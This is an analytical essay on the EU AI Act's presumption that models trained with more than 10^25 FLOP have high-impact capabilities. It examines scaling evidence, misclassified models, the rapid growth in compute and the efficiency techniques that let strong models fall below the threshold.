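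2. Models that pass a capability threshold, raise concerns in the quick checks or are meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis take more thorough tests for specific dangers.

The first tier can screen out the kind of model that the framework is supposed to catch. A model with mediocre general scores but strong virology skills would not reach the capability threshold, and the quick checks do not cover biology or hacking. Unless its developer intended it for a sensitive use, it would never take the second-tier test that could reveal those skills. A short set of biology and hacking questions in the first tier would close most of this gap.

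Safety benchmarks also differ in what they measure. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, mainly tests safeguards. It checks whether a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal help in 12 categories, and Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time. A very capable model that refuses well gets a good result, even though someone who removes the safeguards would have all its abilities. Tests of hacking skill measure what a model can do. So does the "time horizon" of the research group METR, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, which Vanschoren lists under loss of control. Capability results are more useful for deciding which models belong in the upper tier, because the Commission does not let safeguards take a model out of it.

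Safety benchmarks were not ready for legal use in 2025. Vanschoren cites a survey that found 144 sets of safety tests, but many cover only a narrow problem, and some contain questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. Cybersecurity was fairly well covered, while tests for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. Developers used their own frameworks, without common standards. Vanschoren recommends public funding for better tests, shared facilities to keep costs down, and human testers to look for dangers that a fixed list of questions would miss.

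Article 51(1)(a) is narrower than the proposal because it depends on capabilities alone. Safety benchmark results therefore cannot keep a frontier model out of the upper tier or automatically bring a weaker one into it. The Commission could use such results when it designates a model, since Annex XIII lets it consider evaluations along with the model's impact. Making harmful behaviour a second automatic trigger would probably require amending the Act, because it would add a new condition to the test rather than another way to measure the existing one.

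## Why training compute stands in for capability

The Act presumes high-impact capabilities from training compute because developers know that figure before they train a model. They can run benchmarks only after training, and the Commission has not chosen any for the legal test.

### What a rebuttable presumption does

A rebuttable presumption treats one fact as proof of another until someone disproves the second. In many countries, for example, the law presumes that a married woman's husband is the father of her child, and anyone who disagrees has to bring evidence. Under the AI Act, training compute above 10^25 FLOP counts as proof that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

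The presumption lets the Commission rely on the compute figure alone, instead of having to test a model and show that it had reached the frontier. The burden of rebuttal lies with the provider, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes in its summary of the Guidelines. This is reasonable, because the provider has the model, the training records and usually the test results.

Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) describes a stricter version of the rule, in a compromise document from the last days of the negotiations, that automatically classed models above 10^25 FLOP as systemic. Kutterer, in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, compares the right to object to classification with a similar right in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. Under a related law, the Digital Services Act, a platform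 that disputes its classification has to go to court.

A compute threshold also lets providers know early whether the presumption will apply to their model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, describes when a developer learns how much compute a model will take. Three to twelve months before training, the company plans its infrastructure and knows the most compute it could use. One to three months before, it has a rough parameter count (P) and knows how much data (D) it will use, which is enough to estimate compute as 6 × P × D. In the last two weeks, it settles the configuration and commits the machines. Benchmarks can show how the finished model compares with its rivals only after training, which typically takes two to six months.

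Companies value this kind of certainty. The law firm Cravath (2026) argues that if rules apply only to some models, the criteria must be clear, because a test with several qualitative parts would discourage innovation. But the firm doubts that FLOP is a good measure of how sophisticated or dangerous a model is.

### Where the figure of 10^25 came from

According to Kutterer, negotiators debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. The Council's November draft used 10^26, which a prominent July 2023 paper had given as a simple example of a level above which a model might have dangerous capabilities. Kutterer finds it unclear how the lower final figure of 10^25 relates to such capabilities.

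Negotiators most likely set the threshold to cover the best models of the day. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a set of questions and answers published days after the political agreement, justifies the threshold by naming the models it captures, OpenAI's GPT-4 and "likely" Google DeepMind's Gemini. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, gave almost the same list, with perhaps one or two more models.

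OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but a rough estimate supports the Commission. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which peak at 312 trillion operations per second. They also give typical ranges for large training runs, of two to four months at 20% to 60% of peak speed. Assuming 90 days at 35%:

25,000 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

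On this estimate, GPT-4's training compute was about twice the final threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the November draft.

Hacker wanted a lower threshold of 10^24, which would also have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. Hacker argued that these models already posed safety and cybersecurity risks and that their developers could afford to comply, at a cost estimated at about 1% of development spending. This argument is about danger, so it fits poorly with the Act's definition, which is about frontier capabilities. GPT-3.5 was clearly weaker than GPT-4, so a threshold of 10^24 would have presumed frontier capabilities in a model known to lack them.

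### The case for compute

The strongest evidence for using compute as a stand-in for capability comes from scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. As developers use more compute, loss falls fairly regularly, with each tenfold increase in compute multiplying the loss by roughly the same factor. If that factor were 0.9, a hundredfold increase in compute would reduce the loss by 19%. Erben and colleagues show that larger training runs produced lower losses among 231 language models.

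Lower loss does not consistently improve particular skills. According to the same study, compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Compute is therefore better suited to comparing models overall than to finding one that is unusually good at a subject such as virology.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that compute was the most suitable measure then available for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Heim also co-wrote the JRC study, which makes much the same case. Apart from scaling laws and early availability, they point to three practical advantages:

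- Outsiders can check it. Erben and colleagues compared two estimates for each of 23 models, one from the hardware and one from the parameters and data, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Cloud companies also know how many chips a customer used and for how long, without having to see the model. However, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need foreign help to get these records.
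- It is hard to game. A developer can deliberately do badly on a benchmark and still sell a good model. If it cuts training compute and changes nothing else, the model gets worse.
- It tracks cost. A compute threshold spares universities and small companies that could never afford such a training run.

Estimates of the cost of 10^25 FLOP vary. In 2024, the European Commission put it at tens of millions of euros, while Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million. They note that no standard specifies which expenses to include, such as staff and experiments, which may explain part of the gap. Computation also gets cheaper every year, so the threshold excludes fewer companies over time.

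Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an "initial filter" to select models for testing, and do not claim that it measures danger. The safeguards a model ultimately needs would depend on the test results. The Act goes slightly further, because the duty to reduce risks applies as soon as a model enters the upper tier. Heim and Koessler accept such precautions if the regulator can lift them later, as would happen after a successful rebuttal.

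### Hooker's objections and the replies

In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). She concluded that fixed thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. Erben and colleagues answer the main objections one by one.

Hooker's most serious objection is that small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues agree that this will happen, but reply that the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that a filter can be useful without being perfect. That works well for a weak model above the threshold, because closer examination can correct the mistake. But a strong model below the threshold doesn't get that examination, so the Commission can designate it only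 after noticing it by other means.

Hooker also objected that neither the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold nor the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 US executive order had a clear scientific justification. The JRC authors partly concede this and call for transparent reasoning, but they defend compute as a way to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A fixed threshold cannot keep selecting so few models as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The case for compute as a measure is therefore stronger than the case for this particular threshold.

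A third group of objections concerns improvements in data and training methods, which let developers get more capability from each operation. A fixed compute threshold doesn't account for these gains, so Erben and colleagues would revise it over time. They add that developers have mostly used efficiency gains to build better large models rather than to spend less, and that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If so, the most advanced models should still be among those trained with the most compute, even though 10^25 FLOP yields more capability every year.

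Hooker's remaining complaint was that the rules did not explain how to count compute for unusual designs, such as models that use very low-precision numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest counting from the hardware, which works for any design. They also argue that small errors matter little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. This is true of a model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but an error of a factor of 1.4 could change whether a model measured at 8 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the 10^25 threshold.

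The JRC authors report that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened, largely because developers now gain so much from post-training. Their own finding undermines the case for compute more than some of these objections do. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the compute used for fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, at around 1% of pre-training compute. The largest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding a small robotics model. A year later, Erben and colleagues reported that DeepSeek had used about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute for post-training.

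The legal count includes compute from both pre-training and post-training, but an operation in post-training can add far more capability than one in pre-training. A larger share for post-training can therefore make the total a poorer guide to capability. In one experiment that the JRC study describes, extra training with about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Even at the bottom of that range, an enhanced model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like an unenhanced one trained with 10^25.

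The test for high-impact capabilities compares models with each other, so training compute can remain a useful measure even as techniques improve. A technique that every developer adopts can make all models more capable without changing their ranking. The presumption fails when some developers use compute much better than others, or when they gain capabilities in ways the compute count misses, such as training on the outputs of another company's model or running the finished model for longer on each question.

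Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best proxy available before release, because the later gains seem to require extensive pre-training. They say compute thresholds would become useless if developers stopped training larger base models and kept improving old ones with post-training that takes little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025.

### Two kinds of error

The presumption can produce false positives, by including models that are not at the frontier, and false negatives, by missing models that are. The trial scores of Hobbhahn and colleagues, which combine four benchmarks into one number, include examples of both. The frontier here is 0.993, the score of their reference model, GPT-4o.

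For three of the four models below, the developers have published enough to estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens:

- Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP
- Llama 3.1 70B, also from Meta: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

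Anthropic has not published such figures for the fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million, $30 million would buy about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model was probably above the threshold.

| | Score at or above GPT-4o | Score below GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **More than 10^25 FLOP** | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.779): correctly included | Llama 3.1 405B (0.523): false positive |
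| **10^25 FLOP or less** | DeepSeek-V3 (1.827): false negative | Llama 3.1 70B (−0.023): correctly left out |

DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B and scored far higher, yet the presumption covers only Llama 3.1 405B. No choice of reference model for the frontier would make the presumption right about both models. It is right about Llama 3.1 405B only if the frontier score is 0.523 or lower, and right about DeepSeek-V3 only if the frontier score is above 1.827.

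Raising or lowering the compute threshold tenfold would still misclassify two of the four models, as the 10^25 FLOP threshold does. At 10^24 FLOP, the presumption would cover DeepSeek-V3 but wrongly include both Llama models. At 10^26, it would correctly exclude Llama 3.1 405B but miss both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

In the same data, scores within Meta's Llama 3.1 family rose with compute at every step, which helps explain why compute seemed a good proxy for capability. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters and about 7 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, scored −1.800. The 405B model used six times the compute of the 70B model and scored 0.55 higher. DeepSeek-V3, however, used about half the compute of the 70B model and scored 1.85 higher. Compute is a good guide when one developer scales up one method, but here the differences between developers mattered more.

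These scores are only illustrative, because they come from a trial with known faults and an arbitrary reference model. Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 14 more percentage points on GPQA Diamond to match GPT-4o's overall score. That gap is too large to be chance, but a poor test setup could explain it. Four models chosen to represent four categories also cannot show how often the presumption is wrong. Of the nine models that scored at least as high as GPT-4o, only DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B have published parameter and token counts, and those counts put both below 10^25 FLOP. The developers that do not publish these counts include those with the largest budgets, so the share of false negatives among all nine is probably much lower than these two suggest.

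A false positive burdens a company that has every reason to complain and holds the evidence it needs. Anyone burdened by a false negative is unaware of it, since a provider below the threshold gains nothing by announcing that its model has reached the frontier. It could help to investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, as Erben and colleagues suggest. They propose this mainly to catch companies that under-report, but it would also flag an efficient model such as DeepSeek-V3, whose provider may have reported its compute honestly. The Commission could then test the model and, if the results justified it, designate it.

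## Models above 10^25 FLOP that the frontier has left behind

A model can also become a false positive with age. It may match the best models when it is released, in which case the presumption is correct. But its training compute stays above 10^25 FLOP while the models it has to match keep improving.

### The growth of the largest training runs

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of statistics updated in November 2026. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months. As the record rises, 10^25 FLOP becomes a smaller share of it:

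| Release | Largest known run at the time | Estimated FLOP | 10^25 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 48% |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 20% |
| February 2025 | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2.2% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | just under 10^27 | just over 1% |

The first three estimates come from an Epoch AI list of large models. The Grok 4 figure comes from an undated Epoch AI summary, which still lists that model's training run as the largest known. The GPT-6 Astra figure is second-hand, from *AI Loops 101* by the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), which repeats a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations.

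That figure is plausible. OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Running for 90 days at 35% of their peak speed, 100,000 older H100 chips would perform 2.7 × 10^26 operations. The Blackwell chips' higher speed and a longer run could account for the rest.

When negotiators settled on the 10^25 FLOP threshold in December 2023, it was a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run. It is now about a hundredth of the largest. The threshold would need to be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP to be a fifth again.

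The compute used in the largest known training run has grown more slowly than Epoch AI's trend of fivefold a year. It rose almost 50-fold in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, or about threefold a year. Fivefold growth would have led to a run of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by now. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have made larger runs without disclosing them. A developer's newest flagship is also not always its largest run. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, probably because OpenAI was under pressure to release it quickly.

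Growth in training compute could slow further. Part of it has come from training runs lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, fivefold annual growth in compute would drop to about 3.6-fold. Even if compute grew only threefold a year, 10^25 FLOP would be only about a third of 1% of the compute used in the largest run by late 2027.

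The threshold has also become easy to reach for anyone with a large data centre. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 50% utilisation, it could perform 10^25 operations in less than four hours.

### How many models exceed the threshold

No known model exceeded 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2022. Four did by the end of 2023, and 24 by the end of 2024. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33, including Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that were probably below the threshold but might be above it.

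These counts are uncertain because most developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI rates its estimates as precise for only nine of the 33 models and as speculative for ten. Where it lacked training details, it often estimated compute from benchmark scores, using the relationship between the two in other models. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

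The method can also place efficient models above the threshold when their actual compute was below it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from its scores. For a Llama model that used 6.3 × 10^24, the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25. The presumption infers capability from compute and Epoch AI's method does the reverse, so both err when a developer gets unusually good results from its compute.

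The number of models with systemic risk under the Act may also differ from the number on Epoch AI's list. The Act does not cover models that nobody offers in the EU. Epoch AI counts a base model and its fine-tuned variants once, but under the Act, a company that modifies someone else's model heavily enough can become the provider of a new one.

### The forecast to 2028

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They worked in four steps:

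1. They projected the world's total compute for AI. One source implied growth of 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which yields about 4.1-fold.
2. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The rest would go to experiments and to running finished models.
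3. They assumed that the largest run would take between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. They divided the total between large and small models as developers had done from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest run took about 90% of it.
4. They drew models at random from each size class until the compute for that class ran out, then counted the models above each threshold. They repeated this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

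The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two columns count all models released by the end of each year, and the last column counts only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
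| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run hardly changes because the largest run and the total grow together. Suppose the largest run uses 20% of a year's training compute, and the models within a factor of ten of it use 90% in total and 6% each on average. There are then 15 of these models. If every developer uses four times as much compute the next year, the percentages stay the same and there are still 15. But a developer that used 3 × 10^24 FLOP the first year now uses 1.2 × 10^25 and crosses the fixed threshold, even though it still uses the same fraction of the leader's compute.

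Comparing 165 with 15 exaggerates the difference, because 165 is a running total and 15 covers a single year. Judging by the medians, about 48 new models would exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2028, roughly three times as many as would come near the largest run. The running total also includes withdrawn models. If companies offered each model for only two years, about 88 models above 10^25 FLOP would be on offer at the end of 2028, compared with about 31 that came near the largest run in their year of release. That is still a large difference for the AI Office, which has to supervise the models above the threshold.

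Kumar and Manning fitted their method to data from 2017 to 2023, then tested it on 2020 to 2023. Every observed count fell within the method's 90% interval, but because the test years were also in the fitting data, this provides weaker support than a test on new data would. The method also produced 23 models above 10^25 FLOP for the end of 2024, close to the actual 24, but only after they had set the size of that year's largest training run to its known value.

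In mid-2025, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP was close to the forecast. The forecast was 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025, which gives a midpoint of 34, and Epoch AI counted 33. Larger runs seem to have arrived more slowly than forecast. Grok-3, Grok 4 and probably Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10^26 in 2025, at the bottom of the forecast range of three to eleven models. The median forecast was two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026, but the largest known run, GPT-6 Astra, is just below that threshold. Undisclosed training runs could account for some or all of the shortfall. Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025, so the forecast of 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026 remains untested.

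Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives similar results, though it starts from investment in the largest training run instead of the world's total compute. It predicts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24, and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 under its pessimistic assumptions and 528 under its optimistic ones. In the median case, only 11 models released in 2030 would have more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Both forecasts predict that the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow rapidly and that only a small group will be near the top, but they share much of their data, so neither independently confirms the other.

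### GPT-4, three and a half years later

GPT-4, which the Commission cited to justify the threshold, led the field for about a year after its release in March 2023. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by December 2025, the largest data centre could complete more than 20 training runs of that size every month. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have capacity for more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

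Newer models are also far more capable. Even the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, GPT-4's improved successor, is 45 points behind Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 on Epoch AI's index. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, today's leading model would be about 14 points behind in a year if it didn't change.

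GPT-4 almost certainly no longer has high-impact capabilities as Article 3(64) defines them. It is far less capable than the best model or any plausible group of leading models, and would qualify only if the Commission compared it with a model of about the same age. Article 51(1)(a) applies to a model that "has" high-impact capabilities, in the present tense, which counts against the argument that a model keeps its status because it once matched the frontier.

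The presumption still applies, however. It depends on the total compute used for training, which can grow with further training but never shrink. The Act therefore presumes that GPT-4 matches models such as GPT-6 Astra, which took almost 50 times as much compute. No provision ends the classification because a model is old or has fallen behind. For it to end, the provider has to persuade the Commission that the presumption is wrong, or the Commission has to raise the threshold.

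The date of a provider's notification could also matter, because the Commission compares a contested model with the best models at that date. This comparison helps a provider whose model had already fallen behind when the duties began in August 2025, but not one whose model was at the frontier at notification and fell behind a year later.

The transition period makes the mismatch larger. When it ends in August 2027, GPT-4 will be more than four years old. If the top score on Epoch AI's index keeps rising at its recent rate, it will have reached about 184 by then, 55 points above GPT-4o's score.

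A company can avoid much of this problem by withdrawing an old model, as developers of closed models often do anyway. This is harder with open-weight models. Meta could stop distributing Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024 and trained with well over 10^25 FLOP, but other people would still have their copies.

### Whether overtaken models should keep the extra duties

Erben and colleagues think the threshold now covers too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP so that the Commission can concentrate on no more models than it has the staff to evaluate. Kumar and Manning also warn that the growing number of models could strain regulators and overburden developers.

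The burden is likely to be heaviest for companies that are trying to catch up. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, but they can reuse much of the testing and security work they already have to do for their newest models. A company with a single model just above 10^25 FLOP has to set up the whole process for a model that may be years behind the frontier. More companies will be in this position as computation gets cheaper. The JRC study cited a cost of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP in 2025. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If training compute per dollar grew at the same rate, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $2 million in 2028.

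This complaint often comes from Europe, but the list contains only two European models, both from Mistral. Epoch AI estimates 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2. Epoch AI derived the first estimate from the reported training cost and a cloud company's prices, and it is too close to the threshold to show which side the model is on. The second estimate is more clearly above the threshold, and Mistral Large 2 was already behind the best American models in early 2025. The list supports the complaint for one company, and the falling cost of compute suggests that other companies will end up in the same position.

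The case for releasing these models from the extra duties depends on the premise that those duties are justified only near the frontier. One reason to believe this is that the newest models' abilities are the least understood. Erben and colleagues add that people may build defences against a dangerous ability, sometimes with the help of better AI models, so that a model that was once risky no longer is.

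The opposing view is that a model is no less dangerous after a better one appears. On this view, the fixed threshold has the merit of keeping such a model in the upper tier, and the model's rank should not matter to the public.

There is good evidence that models behind the frontier can be dangerous. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of the Firefox browser, which has over 200 million users. It analyzed security patches that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they fixed, and built a working attack on each version for about $1,000. At the time, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. This is a strong reason not to lift the duties on a model as soon as another overtakes it. We can infer little from this test about GPT-4, which is years behind and much less capable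 than GLM-5.3.

The argument for keeping old models in the tier therefore needs two premises. The first is that danger depends on what a model can do, and that defences have not caught up. This is more plausible for biological weapons, against which there may be no comparably quick defence, than for the attacks on Firefox, which faster updates would have stopped. The second premise is that models just above 10^25 FLOP were already dangerous in 2023. Even if the first premise holds, a model that was harmless then may still be harmless now. Negotiators chose 10^25 without showing that the models it covered were dangerous.

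Developers get more capability from the same amount of compute every year. Erben and colleagues point out that a regulator who wanted to cover every model above a certain level of capability would therefore have to lower the compute threshold over time. Anyone who defends the present figure on the grounds that danger depends on a model's absolute capability should expect it to miss a growing number of dangerous new models.

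Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed threshold and one tied to the largest training run depends partly on whether risk comes from absolute compute or from compute relative to the frontier. Erben and colleagues similarly ask whether the regulator's aim is to learn what new models can do or to cover every model with a given capability. The Act's definition fits the first aim better, because it compares models with the most advanced ones. Under that definition, an overtaken model should leave the tier even if it is still dangerous, unless the Commission designates it on other grounds.

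The duties lose their value at different rates. Searching for unknown abilities is most useful when a model is new, and years of public use reveal some of them. Reporting serious incidents remains useful for as long as people use the model, and takes little effort if there are none. Protecting the parameters from theft matters for as long as a thief could do harm with them, but it achieves nothing for Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone has been able to download since 2024. Article 55 nevertheless imposes all four duties on every model it covers, regardless of age.

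## Frontier-level models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP

The compute presumption also misses strong models. DeepSeek-V3 outscored GPT-4o though it was trained with about a third of the threshold compute. Developers now have several ways to get good results from small training runs. Some reduce the total computation a model needs, and others shift computation to work the legal count doesn't include, such as training another model or answering users' questions.

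### How a small training run can produce a strong model

A better algorithm lets a model learn more from the same number of operations. Today's language models are transformers, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments in which transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The advantage grew with scale, so innovations of this kind give the biggest benefit to the companies with the most compute. Better data may account for more of the overall gain than better algorithms. Developers once trained on largely unfiltered web pages, but now they filter the text, adjust the mix of subjects and add material aimed at the tasks they care about.

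In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The teacher answers many questions, and the student trains to reproduce either the answers or the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next word. The student doesn't have to learn from scratch what the teacher already learned. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and was trained with 3% of the compute used to train its teacher.

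Distillation works better for some skills than for others. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives results for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model with 14 billion parameters scored 93.9% on a mathematics benchmark, close to DeepSeek-R1's 97.3%, but only 59.1% on GPQA's science questions, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science.

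Synthetic data is training text that a model writes. A developer can have a model write ten solutions to each problem, discard the wrong ones and train a new model on the rest. The new model then gets better examples than the old one produces on average.

Reinforcement learning goes further, because the model learns from its own attempts. It tries a task, a program or another model grades the result, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models trained this way brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks. The attempts can take far more computation than the learning. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 FLOP to train on it.

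Finally, a finished model can spend more computation on each question, by reasoning for longer or trying several times. Suppose that a model solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts, and that a checker can recognise a correct solution. With five attempts, its chance of success is:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

Each answer takes five times as much compute, but the training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability that takes 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length.

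### How quickly the compute requirement falls

The compute needed to reach a given score falls each year. Researchers call this "algorithmic progress", although much of it may come from data. One way to measure it is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with the least compute at different dates, and fit a line through them.

Estimates of how fast algorithmic progress reduces training compute vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year, but one of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the compute needed to run models, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI estimates about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds yearly reductions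 of 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025 and forecasts about 20-fold over the following year.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objects that the high figures are due to two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, that used compute wastefully. If a model used far more compute than it needed, later models can easily match it with less. This is a fair objection to the figures as a measure of scientific progress, but it matters less for the threshold. The presumption fails whenever a training run below the threshold matches a frontier model, even if the frontier model used more compute than it needed.

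OpenAI's o1, which first appeared as a preview in September 2024, can serve as an example of a 2024 frontier model. Epoch AI offers a speculative figure of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for its training. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the compute needed to repeat its scores two years later is:

C = (4 × 10^25) / r²

| Yearly reduction (r) | Compute needed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
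| 3-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 50-fold | 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the compute requirement would have fallen to the 10^25 FLOP threshold by 2026. At the tenfold rate, it would have fallen to one twenty-fifth of the threshold. DeepSeek reduced the requirement faster than any of these rates with DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. The model came close to o1 on some benchmarks with an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of o1's compute.

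These figures are rough, and models tuned for a benchmark make progress look faster than it is. Most estimates also leave out the compute used to train a teacher model, so some of the apparent saving is compute that someone else used.

A model that matches o1 in 2026 is also not necessarily one of the most advanced models of that year. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 100 times the threshold's compute. If the compute needed to match its scores falls tenfold each year, a developer could match them below the threshold in about two years, or in just over four if it falls threefold each year. In either case, the most advanced models will have improved by then.

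To match today's leading models with a small training run, a developer has to use compute much more efficiently than the leaders do, and the leaders benefit from most of the same advances. Epoch AI considers whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could close the gap by inventing better methods, copying them or distilling the leaders' models. Only distillation clearly favours the smaller company. It may reduce the compute needed across a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is therefore unlikely to equal the very best overall, though it could still join a broad leading group or match the leaders in one skill.

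### The case of DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company, describes two mixture-of-experts models and gives enough detail to estimate their pre-training compute:

- V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens: 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP
- V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and trained on 32 trillion tokens: 6 × (13 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

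Before post-training, V4-Pro was thus 3% below the threshold and V4-Flash 75% below it.

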